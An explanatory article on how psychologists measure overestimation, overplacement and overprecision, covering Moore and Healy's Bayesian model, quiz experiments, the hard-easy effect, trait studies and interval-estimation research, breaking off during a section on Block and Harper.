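# Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision: how human overconfidence is measured, and what the measures show in people and language models

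## The three forms of overconfidence and how each is measured

Overconfidence is more confidence than a person's performance or knowledge warrants. Psychologists usually study it by giving people questions with known answers, asking how well they think they did or how sure they are, and comparing their replies with the facts. Researchers have also used overconfidence to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, business failures and stock market bubbles. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers gave the psychologists' tasks to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

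The word "overconfidence" covers at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is believing that your own performance, ability or chance of success is better than it is. Overplacement is believing that you outdo others by more than you do. Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants. A person can make one of these errors without the others, or combine one with the opposite of another, so each needs its own measure.

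### Estimation and placement

Suppose a class takes a ten-question quiz. Before the teacher hands back the papers, each student writes down the score they think they got and the score they think the class averaged. Overestimation needs only the first of these numbers:

Overestimation = believed own score − actual own score

Tom thinks he answered five questions correctly but answered only three. Subtracting his actual score from his estimate gives an overestimation of two points. A negative result means underestimation.

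Overplacement takes four numbers:

Overplacement = (believed own score − believed score of the other) − (actual own score − actual score of the other)

The first bracket is the lead a student believes they have, and the second is their actual lead. "The other" can be one classmate or, as here, the class average. Some descriptions omit the second bracket. For example, *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck's review of a book by Moore, describes overplacement as a positive difference between people's assessment of themselves and their assessment of others. By that definition, a student who correctly believes she beat the class has overplaced herself. She has not done so under Moore and Healy's formula, because it subtracts her actual lead.

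Three students from the class, whose true average was 6, show how the two measures come apart.

| Student | Believed own score | Actual own score | Believed class average | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5 | 3 | 7 | +2 | (5 − 7) − (3 − 6) = +1 |
| Ines | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | (9 − 6) − (9 − 6) = 0 |
| Maya | 5 | 8 | 7 | −3 | (5 − 7) − (8 − 6) = −4 |

Ines thinks she scored three points above the class average, and she did, so she makes no error. Tom knows he scored below the average but still overplaces himself, because he thinks he trails by two points when he trails by three. Maya believes she scored two points below the average, but she scored two points above it.

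Much of the evidence for overplacement comes from studies that, unlike this table, include no actual scores. The researchers asked a group of people to rate themselves and found that most claimed to be better than the median, the person in the middle. This shows that some people in the group are wrong, but not which ones. The choice of the median matters because most of a group can be above the average but, as Moore and Healy point out, never above the median. For example, if nine students score 8 and one scores 0, the average is 7.2 and nine of the ten are above it.

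### Precision

Maya thinks quiz scores other than 5 are possible. If the teacher asks her how likely each score is, she gives a 50% chance to 5, 20% each to 4 and 6, 4% each to 3 and 7, and 1% each to 2 and 8. This is her subjective probability distribution, which is the set of probabilities a person assigns to all the possible values of an unknown quantity. Its mean, found by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results, is 5, the believed score in the table. The distribution's width is separate from its mean. Maya has put 90% of her probability on scores from 4 to 6, and only 1% on 8, her actual score.

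So she rates her work far too low and, it seems, is far too sure of that rating. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, describe a similar student who was sure of scoring below 60% and coming last in the class, but who got 75% right and finished around the middle. That student underestimates, underplaces and is overprecise at once. In everyday speech nobody would call either student overconfident, since both think badly of their own work. But overprecision concerns how sure a person is of a belief, whether or not the belief is flattering.

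One quiz cannot show whether Maya was overconfident. Events with a 1% chance happen about once in a hundred times, so she may have been unlucky. Other people also can't say exactly how wide her distribution should have been. As Prims and Moore note, that would require knowing her private impression of how the quiz went, and researchers see only a single score. They need a number of judgments of the same kind.

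Suppose, then, that Maya takes 20 quizzes and after each one names a range that she is 90% sure contains her score. That 90% is the confidence level, the probability with which an interval is supposed to contain the true value. When the papers come back, 12 of her 20 ranges turn out to contain the score. Her hit rate, the share of intervals that do contain the true value, is 60%. (Machine-learning papers call it coverage.) The measure of overprecision is the gap:

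Overprecision = confidence level − hit rate

For Maya it is 90 − 60, or 30 percentage points. Bad luck is now an unlikely explanation, because if each of her ranges had a 90% chance of containing the score, independently of the others, she would do this badly only about four times in 10,000. A hit rate above the confidence level would mean underprecision, which Moore and Healy found less common in the literature than underestimation or underplacement.

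The same calculation works when many people each make one judgment. In an example from Moore and Healy, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-item quiz, but 20 of them scored above 5. At most 80% were right, so the group is overprecise by at least ten percentage points, even though every student who was wrong did better than expected. Researchers more often ask about facts than about scores. For example, they ask people for an interval that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Such intervals usually contain the truth far less than 90% of the time.

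A person whose hit rate matches the confidence level is well calibrated. More generally, calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right, so 70% of the statements a calibrated person makes with 70% confidence are true. It describes a set of judgments, not a single one. Good calibration doesn't show that a person knows when they are likely to be wrong. Maya could reach a 90% hit rate by answering "between 0 and 10" on nine quizzes, which cannot miss, and "exactly 0" on the tenth, which almost certainly will. She would be perfectly calibrated, but her intervals would tell the teacher nothing. Researchers therefore also have to check whether wider intervals go with larger errors.

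A second way to measure overprecision compares widths directly, without using hits and misses. Prims and Moore asked each participant for a subjective probability distribution of the score of another participant, picked at random. A fully informed person would report the actual spread of everyone's scores, so the researchers could subtract the variance of the participant's distribution from the variance of the actual scores (the average squared distance from the mean). If the scores in Maya's class have a variance of 4 and her distribution for a random classmate has a variance of 1.5, she is overprecise by 2.5.

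The two measures can give different results. A distribution with the right width but in the wrong place passes the variance test and still misses the truth far too often. A distribution wider than the real spread of the class's scores isn't necessarily a mistake, because a student who doesn't know how hard the others found the quiz has good reason to spread the probabilities further.

Krueger and Heck call overprecision the least intuitive of the three forms because people do not routinely put 90% ranges around what they say. Researchers therefore have to measure it with an unfamiliar kind of question, and the choice of question can affect the answer.

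### Why confidence in single answers mixes two forms

In the most popular method in the field, people give the probability that each of their answers is correct, rather than an interval or a distribution. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants picked an answer and then gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct. Across the questions, this probability, called item confidence, was systematically higher than the share of answers that were right.

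That result is clearly overconfidence, but the data cannot show which kind. Suppose a person answers ten such questions, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets six right. She expected to get eight right, which is overestimation by two points out of ten. She was also 80% sure of beliefs that were true 60% of the time, which is overprecision by 20 percentage points. Both figures come from the same subtraction, because the belief "I am right about absinthe" is both a belief about the world and an estimate of one's own performance on that question. Anyone who is too sure of the answer therefore also overestimates their performance.

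Moore and Healy argue that a method can separate the two forms only if people can show one without the other. It must therefore be possible for somebody to be too sure of having done badly, as Maya was. A question with two options doesn't allow this. Somebody who is very sure that "precious stone" is the wrong answer is also very sure that absinthe is a liqueur, and would choose that answer. The scale starts at 50% for the same reason, since a person who puts the chance of being right below one half thinks the other option is more likely and should have chosen it.

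One remedy is to ask people how many questions they think they got right in total. If the person in the example guesses six after her ten answers, she has not overestimated her score, and her excess confidence in individual answers looks more like overprecision. If she guesses eight, she has overestimated her score. Asking her for the probability of each score from zero to ten shows how certain she is as well as her best estimate.

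### One word and contradictory findings

Moore and Healy counted how often researchers had studied each form. A search for "overconfidence" in PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature, returned 365 hits, of which 72% were empirical studies. About 64% of those studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. The 5% figure understates interest in overplacement because many who study it use other words for it; a search for "better-than-average" returned another 146 articles.

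The other two figures are less solid because they depend on how one classifies ambiguous studies. Roughly 74% of the studies that Moore and Healy classified as overestimation, or about 47% of the empirical literature, used item confidence, a method that cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. If one classified those studies as overprecision instead, the shares would be about 17% for overestimation and 78% for overprecision.

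Researchers tended to assume that the three forms had the same psychological causes, and often treated overestimation and overplacement as interchangeable signs of a wish to think well of oneself. Under that assumption, the findings contradict each other. Studies that reported strong overestimation mostly used hard tasks, such as difficult trivia questions, while those that reported strong overplacement mostly asked about easy ones, such as driving a car or getting along with other people. But people routinely rate themselves below the median on hard tasks, such as juggling or riding a unicycle, and tend to underestimate how well they did on easy ones. Studies of hard tasks could therefore provide good evidence for or against overconfidence, depending on which form they measured.

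Researchers have had a dispute of this sort about smokers. One side had evidence that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, which makes them too pessimistic. The other had evidence that smokers believe they run less risk than other smokers, which cannot be true of smokers in general and makes them too optimistic. Moore and Healy accept both findings, which mean that smokers underestimate their own chance of avoiding the disease and overplace themselves against other smokers, much as people do after an easy quiz. They attribute this to people knowing little about their own risks and even less about everyone else's.

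Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data about how overestimation and overplacement are related, depending on whether they compare people or tasks. Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 cases, each with a true score, an estimate of that score and an estimate of the average other person's score. Across all the cases, which amounts to comparing people, overestimation and overplacement (in the version without the second bracket) had a correlation of +0.25. A positive correlation is expected, since the same self-estimate goes into both. When they first averaged the estimates at each level of true score, which in effect compares easy tasks with hard ones, the correlation was −0.98.

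The same difference matters for the open question of whether some people are simply more overconfident than others. Moore and Healy concluded that the three forms do not reflect one underlying construct. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, measured all three across different subjects and at different times, and found only mixed evidence that overconfidence behaves like a stable trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, disagree. They accept that any two measures of overconfidence tend to correlate only modestly, but when they analysed many measures together, using the methods psychologists use to study traits, they found a common core in all three forms that was stable over short and long periods. This is evidence about how people differ, and it does not make the three measures interchangeable, because a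 group of people can share such a core and still overestimate their scores and underplace themselves on a hard quiz.

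## Experiments that measure all three forms on the same quiz

After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores and also to believe that others outscored them. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that anyone is vain or modest. People know roughly how they did and know less about how others did, and they rely on their prior expectations for what they don't know.

### A model of what a quiz taker knows

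In Moore and Healy's model, a person's score X is the sum of two parts:

X = S + L

S is the average score on the quiz, which measures how easy the quiz is. L is the personal part, the number of points by which skill or luck puts this person above or below that average. Before the quiz, a student expects S to be m, and her uncertainty about it has variance vS. She expects everyone's personal part, including her own, to vary around zero with variance vL, so she doesn't start out believing that she is better than others.

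After the quiz, but before she sees her result, she has an impression of how she did. This impression is a noisy signal of her score:

Y = X + E

E is the error in her impression, with mean zero and variance vE. The model treats S, L and E as independent and normally distributed.

Suppose her impression is better than she expected. The quiz may have been easy, she may have done well personally, or her impression may be too rosy. Under Bayes's law, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, she should divide the surprise, Y − m, among these three causes in proportion to their variances. Her own score includes the first two:

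Estimate of own score = m + (vS + vL)/(vS + vL + vE) × (Y − m)

Another student took the same quiz but has a different personal part, about which she has learned nothing. Only the ease of the quiz carries over:

Estimate of another's score = m + vS/(vS + vL + vE) × (Y − m)

Each estimate is therefore a weighted average of what she expected, m, and what she experienced. The weight on m is vE/(vS + vL + vE) for her own score and (vL + vE)/(vS + vL + vE) for someone else's. The second weight is larger whenever people differ, so her estimate for others stays closer to m.

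Take a prior mean of 5, with vS = 4, vL = 2 and vE = 2. The weight on the prior is then one quarter for herself and one half for others. On an easy quiz, where she and the average student both score 9, her impression will on average be 9, and she estimates:

- Own score: ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 9 = 8
- Another's score: ½ × 5 + ½ × 9 = 7

She underestimates her score by one point. She also overplaces herself, believing she is a point ahead of other students when their scores are equal. On a hard quiz, where she and the average student both score 1, the same weights give estimates of 2 for herself and 3 for others. She therefore overestimates her score by a point and underplaces herself by a point.

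Moore and Healy's 2008 article appears to contain a slip in the formula for estimating one's own score. It gives the weight as (vL + vE)/(vS + vL + vE), which by the article's own assumptions belongs to the estimate of another's score. With that weight, the student who scored 9 would guess 7 for both herself and others, so she would not misplace herself until she learned her result. Even a student with a perfect impression of her score would not fully believe it, although Moore and Healy write that she should. Either weight puts the estimate between the prior and the signal, so the slip doesn't change the direction of the errors in estimation. *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter paper by Moore and Healy on the same research, sets out the model without this formula.

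The student in the example makes reasonable use of what she knows. If quizzes are, on average, as hard as she expects, her errors cancel out over many quizzes. The errors become visible when a researcher who knows the true scores separates the easy quizzes from the hard ones. Moore and Healy do not think that people follow Bayes's law exactly. Their account predicts the direction of the errors as long as people's estimates fall somewhere between their expectations and the evidence. Moore and Healy also expected practice and feedback to help little, because a person who already makes the best use of poor information has little to correct.

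### The experiment with 18 quizzes

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, such as geography and music. The order was random, except that every block of three contained one quiz of each difficulty. Students earned more the higher they ranked on a quiz.

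Before each quiz, the students gave a probability for each score they might get, from 0 to 10, by moving sliders whose values always added up to 100%. They did the same for the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. After the quiz, they gave both distributions again. They then marked their own answers and gave a final distribution for the other person's score before learning it.

The researchers paid for these predictions with a quadratic scoring rule, a formula under which people earn most, on average, by reporting what they believe. The payment in dollars was:

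1 + 2p − (the sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities)

Here p is the probability that the student gave to her actual score. A student who put 100% on one score earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that she scored 7 and a 30% chance that she scored 8. She can expect to earn $1.58 if she reports those numbers, but only $1.40 if she claims to be certain of 7.

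Before the quizzes, students expected an average of 5.36 points both for themselves and for the other person. The next table gives their average beliefs after taking a quiz but before marking it.

| Quiz | Actual own score | Believed own score | Believed score of the other | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
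| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

(The last column also subtracts the students' actual leads over the people they were paired with, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two belief columns.)

All four errors are in the direction Moore and Healy predicted, but they are much larger on the hard quizzes than on the easy ones, even though the simple model uses the same weights for both. The averages imply that students put a weight of about 6% on their prior when they estimated their own scores on easy quizzes, and about 16% on hard ones. When they estimated the other person's score, the weights were about 16% and 46%. Moore and Healy attribute the difference to easy questions giving people better information. Someone who answers "What is the capital of the United States?" knows that the answer is right and that most others will know it too, but someone who guesses at the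 best-selling album of all time doesn't know whether the guess is right or whether others will know the answer.

Across the 18 quizzes, those that raised average overestimation tended to lower average overplacement, with a correlation of −.64. Among students taking the same quiz, the correlation averaged +.29, because both measures use the student's own scores.

The students' prior expectations also helped predict their later beliefs. In a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each predictor, one extra point of prior expectation went with 0.08 extra points in a student's estimate of their own score and 0.28 in their estimate of the other person's. One extra point in the student's actual score went with 0.86 and 0.31 extra points, respectively. This fits the claim that people lean on their expectations more when they judge others. But the ease of the quiz also predicted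 beliefs about the other person (a coefficient of 0.35), even after allowing for the student's own score. The students must have had some sense of how hard the questions were for other people, which the simple model leaves out.

The students still misplaced themselves after learning their own scores. On hard quizzes they believed they trailed the other person by 1.45 points before marking their answers and by 1.70 points afterwards. On easy quizzes their believed lead hardly changed, from 0.39 to 0.37 points. In the worked example, the student who learns that she scored 9 raises her estimate for others only to about 7.7, so her believed lead grows from 1 to 1.3 points. The believed gap widened in this way on the hard quizzes but not on the easy ones. Although the students got full feedback after every quiz, neither overestimation nor overplacement declined steadily over the six blocks.

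Prims and Moore repeated the comparison with a task whose difficulty they could change without changing the questions. Participants guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 40 pounds of the true weight in the easy condition, or within 3 pounds in the hard condition. In all five of their studies, people in the hard condition overestimated their scores (by 1.2 to 2.6 points) and underplaced themselves (by 0.1 to 0.5 points). People in the easy condition underestimated their scores and overplaced themselves.

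A hard task doesn't always produce underplacement. When Li and colleagues used the photographs with a margin of 10 pounds, participants got only 1.9 out of 10 right on average. They thought they had got 5.4 right and that others had got 5.3, so they overestimated their scores by 3.5 on average but hardly misplaced themselves. The model can fit this result if people had almost no idea how they were doing, because with a very large vE both estimates stay near the prior. Placement therefore depends on whether a task feels hard to the people doing it.

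Another of their tasks fits the model less well. Participants saw ten blurred pictures for a quarter of a second each and chose one of two descriptions for each. Guessing alone would give 5 correct answers on average. Participants got 5.6 but believed they had got 2.4. They may have counted only the pictures they thought they had recognised and forgotten that guesses are often right. The model assumes that people's impressions are correct on average, and here they were far too low.

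### Overprecision in the same experiment

Moore and Healy also used the students' distributions to measure how sure the students were. For each distribution, they found the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. On average, these ranges covered 3.11 of the 11 possible scores and held 90.5% of the probability. The figure exceeds 90% partly because students put all their probability on a single score in a fifth of the distributions. The actual score fell inside the range only 73.1% of the time, so the students were overprecise by about 17 percentage points.

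The hit rate was 55.1% before the quiz, 85.6% after it, and 84.4% once the students had marked their own answers and were judging only the other person. The students were most overprecise before the quiz, when they knew least, but their hit rates stayed significantly below their confidence at the later stages. Unlike the errors of estimation and placement, overprecision did not reverse with difficulty. It appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes, in judgments of self and of others, and when the researchers used 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% ranges instead. Even so, students who spread their probabilities more widely tended to make larger errors.

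Moore and Healy say that their theory explains little about when overprecision should occur. The model describes how a person should combine an expectation with an impression, given how reliable she thinks each is, but it doesn't explain why she would think them more reliable than they are.

Suppose the student in the example believes the error in her impression has a variance of 0.5, when it is really 2. After scoring 9, she estimates 8.7 for herself instead of 8. Her distribution is too narrow, but its mean is closer to the truth, so overprecision has reduced her underestimation. Moore and Healy conclude that overprecision also reduces errors of placement. In the model, that depends on what she is too sure about. When she trusts her own impression too much, her estimate for others rises only from 7 to 7.5, so the lead she believes she has grows slightly. That lead shrinks if she instead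 underestimates how much people differ from one another.

Comparisons of variances gave less consistent results. Moore and Healy found that the actual variance of scores on a quiz exceeded the variance students expected by 2.3 on average, which agrees with the low hit rates. In Prims and Moore's first study, however, participants expected their scores on the photographs to have a variance of about 3, and the actual variance was only about 1, so by this measure they were underprecise. In the fourth study, the average participant was again underprecise about others, but participants were on average 34% sure that they had estimated their own score exactly, and only 12% of them had.

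### Wanting to think well of oneself

The older explanation for overplacement, often called the "better-than-average effect", is that people like to think well of themselves. This motive can explain why most drivers consider themselves better than the median driver, but it can't easily explain why people underplace themselves on hard tasks. Moore and Healy cite a study in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. They also point out that beginners, for whom driving is hard, think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better.

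Supporters of the motivational account can point to evidence that people claim superiority mostly in things they control, where success reflects well on them. Moore and Healy instead explain this evidence by what people know about themselves and others. If chance decides the outcome, nobody has better information about themselves than about others, so the model gives people no reason to place themselves above or below anyone else. If people have control, the model predicts that they will think they are better than others on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. Moore and Daylian Cain found this pattern in 2007, which a wish to feel superior can't fully explain because it would not make people think they are worse than others on hard tasks.

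The model cannot explain some other findings. As a test approaches, people lower their estimates of how well they will do, and they give lower estimates for a real task than for a hypothetical one. Moore and Healy accept that these effects are real and that motives probably cause them. They also concede that people misplace themselves more when researchers ask for a direct comparison ("Are you better than others?") than when researchers ask for two separate scores, which their model doesn't predict.

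Moore and Healy's model also does not fully explain differences between populations. *Overconfidence Is Universal?* describes evidence that some non-Western populations are far less overconfident than Westerners, and are sometimes underconfident. The differences also appear on hidden behavioural measures, so they are not just due to how modestly people present themselves. The model allows for these differences, because a person can start out expecting to be better or worse than others, but it does not explain why that expectation would vary between populations.

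### Random error and the hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is the tendency for confidence to exceed accuracy on hard tasks and fall short of it on easy ones. Researchers had studied it for decades by measuring people's confidence in individual answers, and some had concluded that random error was enough to produce it. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on how the answers were sorted. It then reproduced both results with a model in which people report their true judgments with random error.

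Suppose someone's private confidence is perfectly calibrated, but she sometimes reports a number ten points too high or too low. She privately holds some of the answers she calls 100% certain with only 90% confidence, and a tenth of those are wrong. If a researcher collects the answers she called 100% certain, she looks overconfident. If the researcher instead collects the questions she is sure to get right, she looks underconfident, because she can't report more than 100% and every reporting error lowers her average.

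Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added a second statistical problem. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so when overconfidence is compared with accuracy, any luck in the accuracy score affects both. Suppose four people are each 75% confident and would each get 75% right in the long run. On one set of questions, two get 80% and two get 70%. The two low scorers look overconfident by five points and the two high scorers look underconfident by five, although none of them has a bias.

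They also argued that researchers' choice of questions makes people look overconfident. Question writers like surprising facts, and a rule of thumb that usually works, such as "the city I have heard of is the larger one", fails on trick questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from ordinary sets of two-option questions with 35 from representative sets, for which researchers drew the questions at random from a defined group, such as all countries. Average confidence was 73% on both types of set. Accuracy was 64% on the ordinary sets and 72% on the representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 percentage points on the ordinary sets and 1 on the representative ones.

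Critics had already objected that representative questions are simply easier. To check this, Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of ordinary and representative questions, matched at 65% accuracy. Overconfidence was 10 points on the ordinary sets and 5 on the representative ones. The choice of questions therefore affected overconfidence even when difficulty was equal, but some overconfidence remained on hard questions that nobody had picked for being tricky.

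They then corrected 17 representative sets from their own laboratory for the limits of the scale and for the shared accuracy figure. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.7 to a rise of 0.7). They describe the hard-easy effect as nearly eliminated, which is fair for these data, though the interval still allows a moderate effect. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding it therefore reveals little about how people form their confidence.

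Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of the statistical explanation seemed to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Also, showing that error can produce a pattern doesn't show that error produced all of it in a given study.

Moore and Healy regard their theory as consistent with the account of Erev and colleagues, since both start from people's imperfect knowledge of their own performance. Their theory mainly adds the role of prior expectations and an explanation of placement, to which nobody had yet applied the noise accounts. Luck in the scores cannot explain their results, because they set the difficulty of the quizzes in advance and average scores differed by eight points. The limits of the scale could explain some of the results, since students averaged 0.71 on the hard quizzes and someone who scores 0 cannot underestimate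 their score.

The best evidence for the role of expectations is that students who gave higher estimates before the quiz also gave higher estimates after it. But this correlation could also arise because some students tend to give high numbers both times. A stronger test would be to give people different expectations of the same quiz and check whether their errors changed accordingly.

### Whether some people are more overconfident than others

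Moore and Healy's theory concerns tasks and information and does not explain differences between people. Their experiment included measures of personality, gender, narcissism and cognitive ability, and none correlated significantly with any of the three forms. With 82 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed weak correlations.

Prims and Moore looked for age differences in five studies. Overestimation did not change significantly with age in any of them, and overplacement did in only one. Older people gave narrower distributions for other people's scores, but the correlation was weak, at .11 across the first four studies and .14 in the fifth, whose participants were business school graduates aged 21 to 94. Narrower distributions were often closer to the truth, because participants in most of these studies expected scores to vary more than they did. But older people were also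 surer that they had estimated their own scores exactly, and participants in general were too sure of this. When Prims and Moore instead asked for intervals around the area of a shape, they found no relation with age.

Other evidence on demographic differences is also mixed. Egan (2024), in a working paper for the Behavioural Insights Team, reported that older and less educated respondents were more likely to be overconfident and that men and women did not differ notably. Men overplaced themselves more than women did in three of Prims and Moore's five studies, and the other two showed no significant difference.

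Li and colleagues tested whether the same people are overconfident on different tasks. They asked 381 baseball fans to predict the results of games, solve visual puzzles and guess weights from photographs. The correlation between pairs of tasks averaged .12 for overestimation, .10 for overplacement and .68 for overprecision. When 138 of them returned ten months later, the figures were .15, .19 and .65.

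The high correlation for overprecision shows only that people who spread their probabilities widely on one task also do so on another. This is because the researchers used the variance measure, and the actual variance of everyone's scores is the same for every participant. The consistent spread could reflect a lasting level of certainty or just a habit in using the sliders.

Li and colleagues measured certainty in several ways after a single task. The 242 participants estimated their scores on the blurred pictures, then rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, placed a bet, gave a 90% interval and filled in a distribution. The correlations between these measures averaged only .11, compared with .46 in a simulation of people with consistent beliefs and similarly noisy answers. Among 163 basketball fans who predicted the margin of a game, the average correlation was .20. So someone who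 looks very certain on one measure may not look certain on another.

Other researchers think the trait is real but hard to detect with ordinary tasks. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) designed the blurred-picture task to measure stable differences in overestimation. The two sides then collaborated on *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, agreeing on the tests and registering their predictions before collecting data from 942 American adults. They used tasks on which performance was supposed to be random, so that differences in skill would not affect the results. Some people still consistently expected to do well, and the two teams concluded that overconfidence might be a trait. Li and colleagues, several of whom took part in the collaboration, later cautioned that the study relied on one kind of confidence question, which can make people look more consistent than they are.

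Lawson and colleagues also tried to rule out skill as the explanation for the common core they found in the three forms. The core remained when they minimised the correlations in accuracy between tasks. People with more of it tended to be more narcissistic and less open to evidence against their own views. This gives motives a role in who is overconfident, even if motives can't explain why most people underplace themselves on a hard quiz.

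The two sides disagree more about what to do with the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Suppose any two measures of overconfidence have a correlation of .15, about what Li and colleagues found for overestimation. If a researcher averages 20 such measures, and a single trait accounts for the correlations between them, the average has a reliability of about .78, which is respectable for a personality test. But the average would have a correlation of only about .34 with overconfidence on one further task. So there can be a stable trait, as Lawson and colleagues argue, even if one quiz is a poor way to find out who has it.

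## Interval-estimation experiments and how often the intervals miss

Moore and Healy worked out their students' 90% ranges from the probabilities the students gave to each score. Most research on overprecision uses a simpler method, interval production, in which the researcher sets a confidence level and the participant supplies the interval. For example, in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran asked 103 people in Pittsburgh for a low and a high estimate of the city's high temperature a month later, chosen so that they were 90% sure the actual temperature would fall between the two.

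### How the task works

Researchers usually ask each participant many questions. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) put 40 questions, half about the University of California, San Diego, and half about the information technology industry, to students at the university and people who worked in the industry. For each question, participants wrote a low and a high value so that they were 90% confident the truth lay between them. The researchers showed them a completed example, told them to expect about four misses, and assured them that no question was meant to be tricky. They calculated each person's hit rate, counting a true value exactly on a bound as a hit.

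This procedure scores a person's certainty separately from the direction of their errors. Suppose someone thinks the Nile is about 4,000 kilometres long and gives an interval of 2,000 to 7,000. The true length is about 6,650, so she scores a hit even though her guess is poor. Someone else makes a much better guess of 6,500 but misses because his interval is only 6,450 to 6,550. A miss counts the same whether the truth is above or below the interval, and neither person has to rate their own ability. Because the researcher has fixed the confidence level, people can express more certainty only by giving a narrower interval.

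### Alpert and Raiffa's students

Decision analysts, who advise people on choices under uncertainty, often need an expert's probability distribution for an unknown quantity. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa studied how well untrained people could supply one and whether they could learn to do it better. They circulated the paper in 1969, but it did not appear in print until 1982. In 1976, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities*, their review of the early research, called it "surely the most referenced rough draft in the literature of decision making".

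The participants were mostly students at Harvard Business School who knew the basics of decision analysis. They estimated ten quantities, such as how many eggs the United States produced in 1965 and what share of the students answering the questionnaire preferred bourbon to Scotch. For each quantity they gave several fractiles, which are values with a stated probability that the truth lies below them. For example, a student's .25 fractile for egg production is the number that the student thinks has a 25% chance of being above the true figure. The .25 and .75 fractiles form a 50% interval, and the .01 and .99 fractiles a 98% interval.

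Only about 33% of the 50% intervals contained the true value. The 98% intervals missed it 46% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

Alpert and Raiffa asked other groups of students for different extremes. One group gave .001 and .999 fractiles, so the true value should have fallen outside their intervals once in 500 times, but it did so 40% of the time. The miss rate was 38% for students who gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and 47% for those who gave the minimum and maximum possible values. The students' intervals therefore hardly reflected how much certainty the researchers had asked for.

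Alpert and Raiffa tested whether people judge the middle of a distribution reasonably well and only fail to imagine its extremes. They took some students' answers to questions about proportions, fitted a smooth curve to the three middle fractiles, and used the curve to calculate the extremes. The calculated extremes did no better than the ones the students had given, so the middle fractiles were also too close together.

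Discouraged by these results, they tried training three more groups. Each group estimated ten quantities, received a long report explaining its results, and then estimated ten new quantities. The report included the plea "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"

| Students | 50% intervals containing the truth, before and after | 98% intervals missing the truth, before and after |
|---|---|---|
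| Two groups | 33%, then 44% | 39%, then 23% |
| Group including students from other departments | 36%, then 43% | 21%, then 9% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |

Every group did better after training, but even the best group's intervals still missed more than four times as often as they should have. The students may have become better at judging what they didn't know, or they may have just widened every interval, as they were told to. Some of the change could also have come from easier quantities in the later test.

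### What practice, information and subject matter change

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people's intervals were too narrow in almost every interval-estimation study. Typically, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside people's 98% intervals.

Longer training reduced misses further in some studies. Schaefer and Borcherding (1973) had 22 students estimate 18 proportions in each of four sessions, with extensive feedback after every session, and misses of the 98% intervals fell from 39% to 12%. Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) gave two groups feedback over five or six sessions, and their misses fell from 32% to 20% and from 46% to 24%. Advice without feedback could make calibration worse. Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged 37 graduate students to check that their 50% intervals held half of the probability. Most who then adjusted their intervals made them narrower, and the group's 50% intervals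 contained the truth only 25% of the time.

People's intervals miss too often even when they are given relevant information. Brown (1973) asked 31 people 14 questions, each accompanied by extensive historical data. When estimating the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they could see its value for every quarter from early 1962 to mid-1970. Their 98% intervals missed 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their intervals. On the other three, the figures had steadily risen or fallen, and any simple continuation of the trend came close to the true value.

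How often intervals miss depends heavily on the subject of the questions. Pitz (1974) asked people to divide the possible values of each quantity into three equally likely parts, so the middle part should have contained the truth 33% of the time. It did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people, so people were underprecise on this last topic. Even Alpert and Raiffa's students did fairly well on two questions about their own group's preferences. Their 50% intervals contained the truth 58% of the time, though the truth still fell outside their extreme fractiles 17% of the time. Some weather forecasters also gave well-calibrated intervals for the next day's temperature.

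In an experiment reported in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) asked 100 psychology students to give 50% intervals for familiar or unfamiliar quantities. Half the students estimated 12 things they had probably seen for themselves, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel or the height of a soft-drink can. The others estimated 12 things they probably hadn't, such as the area of Singapore. The researchers matched the true values in the two sets for size.

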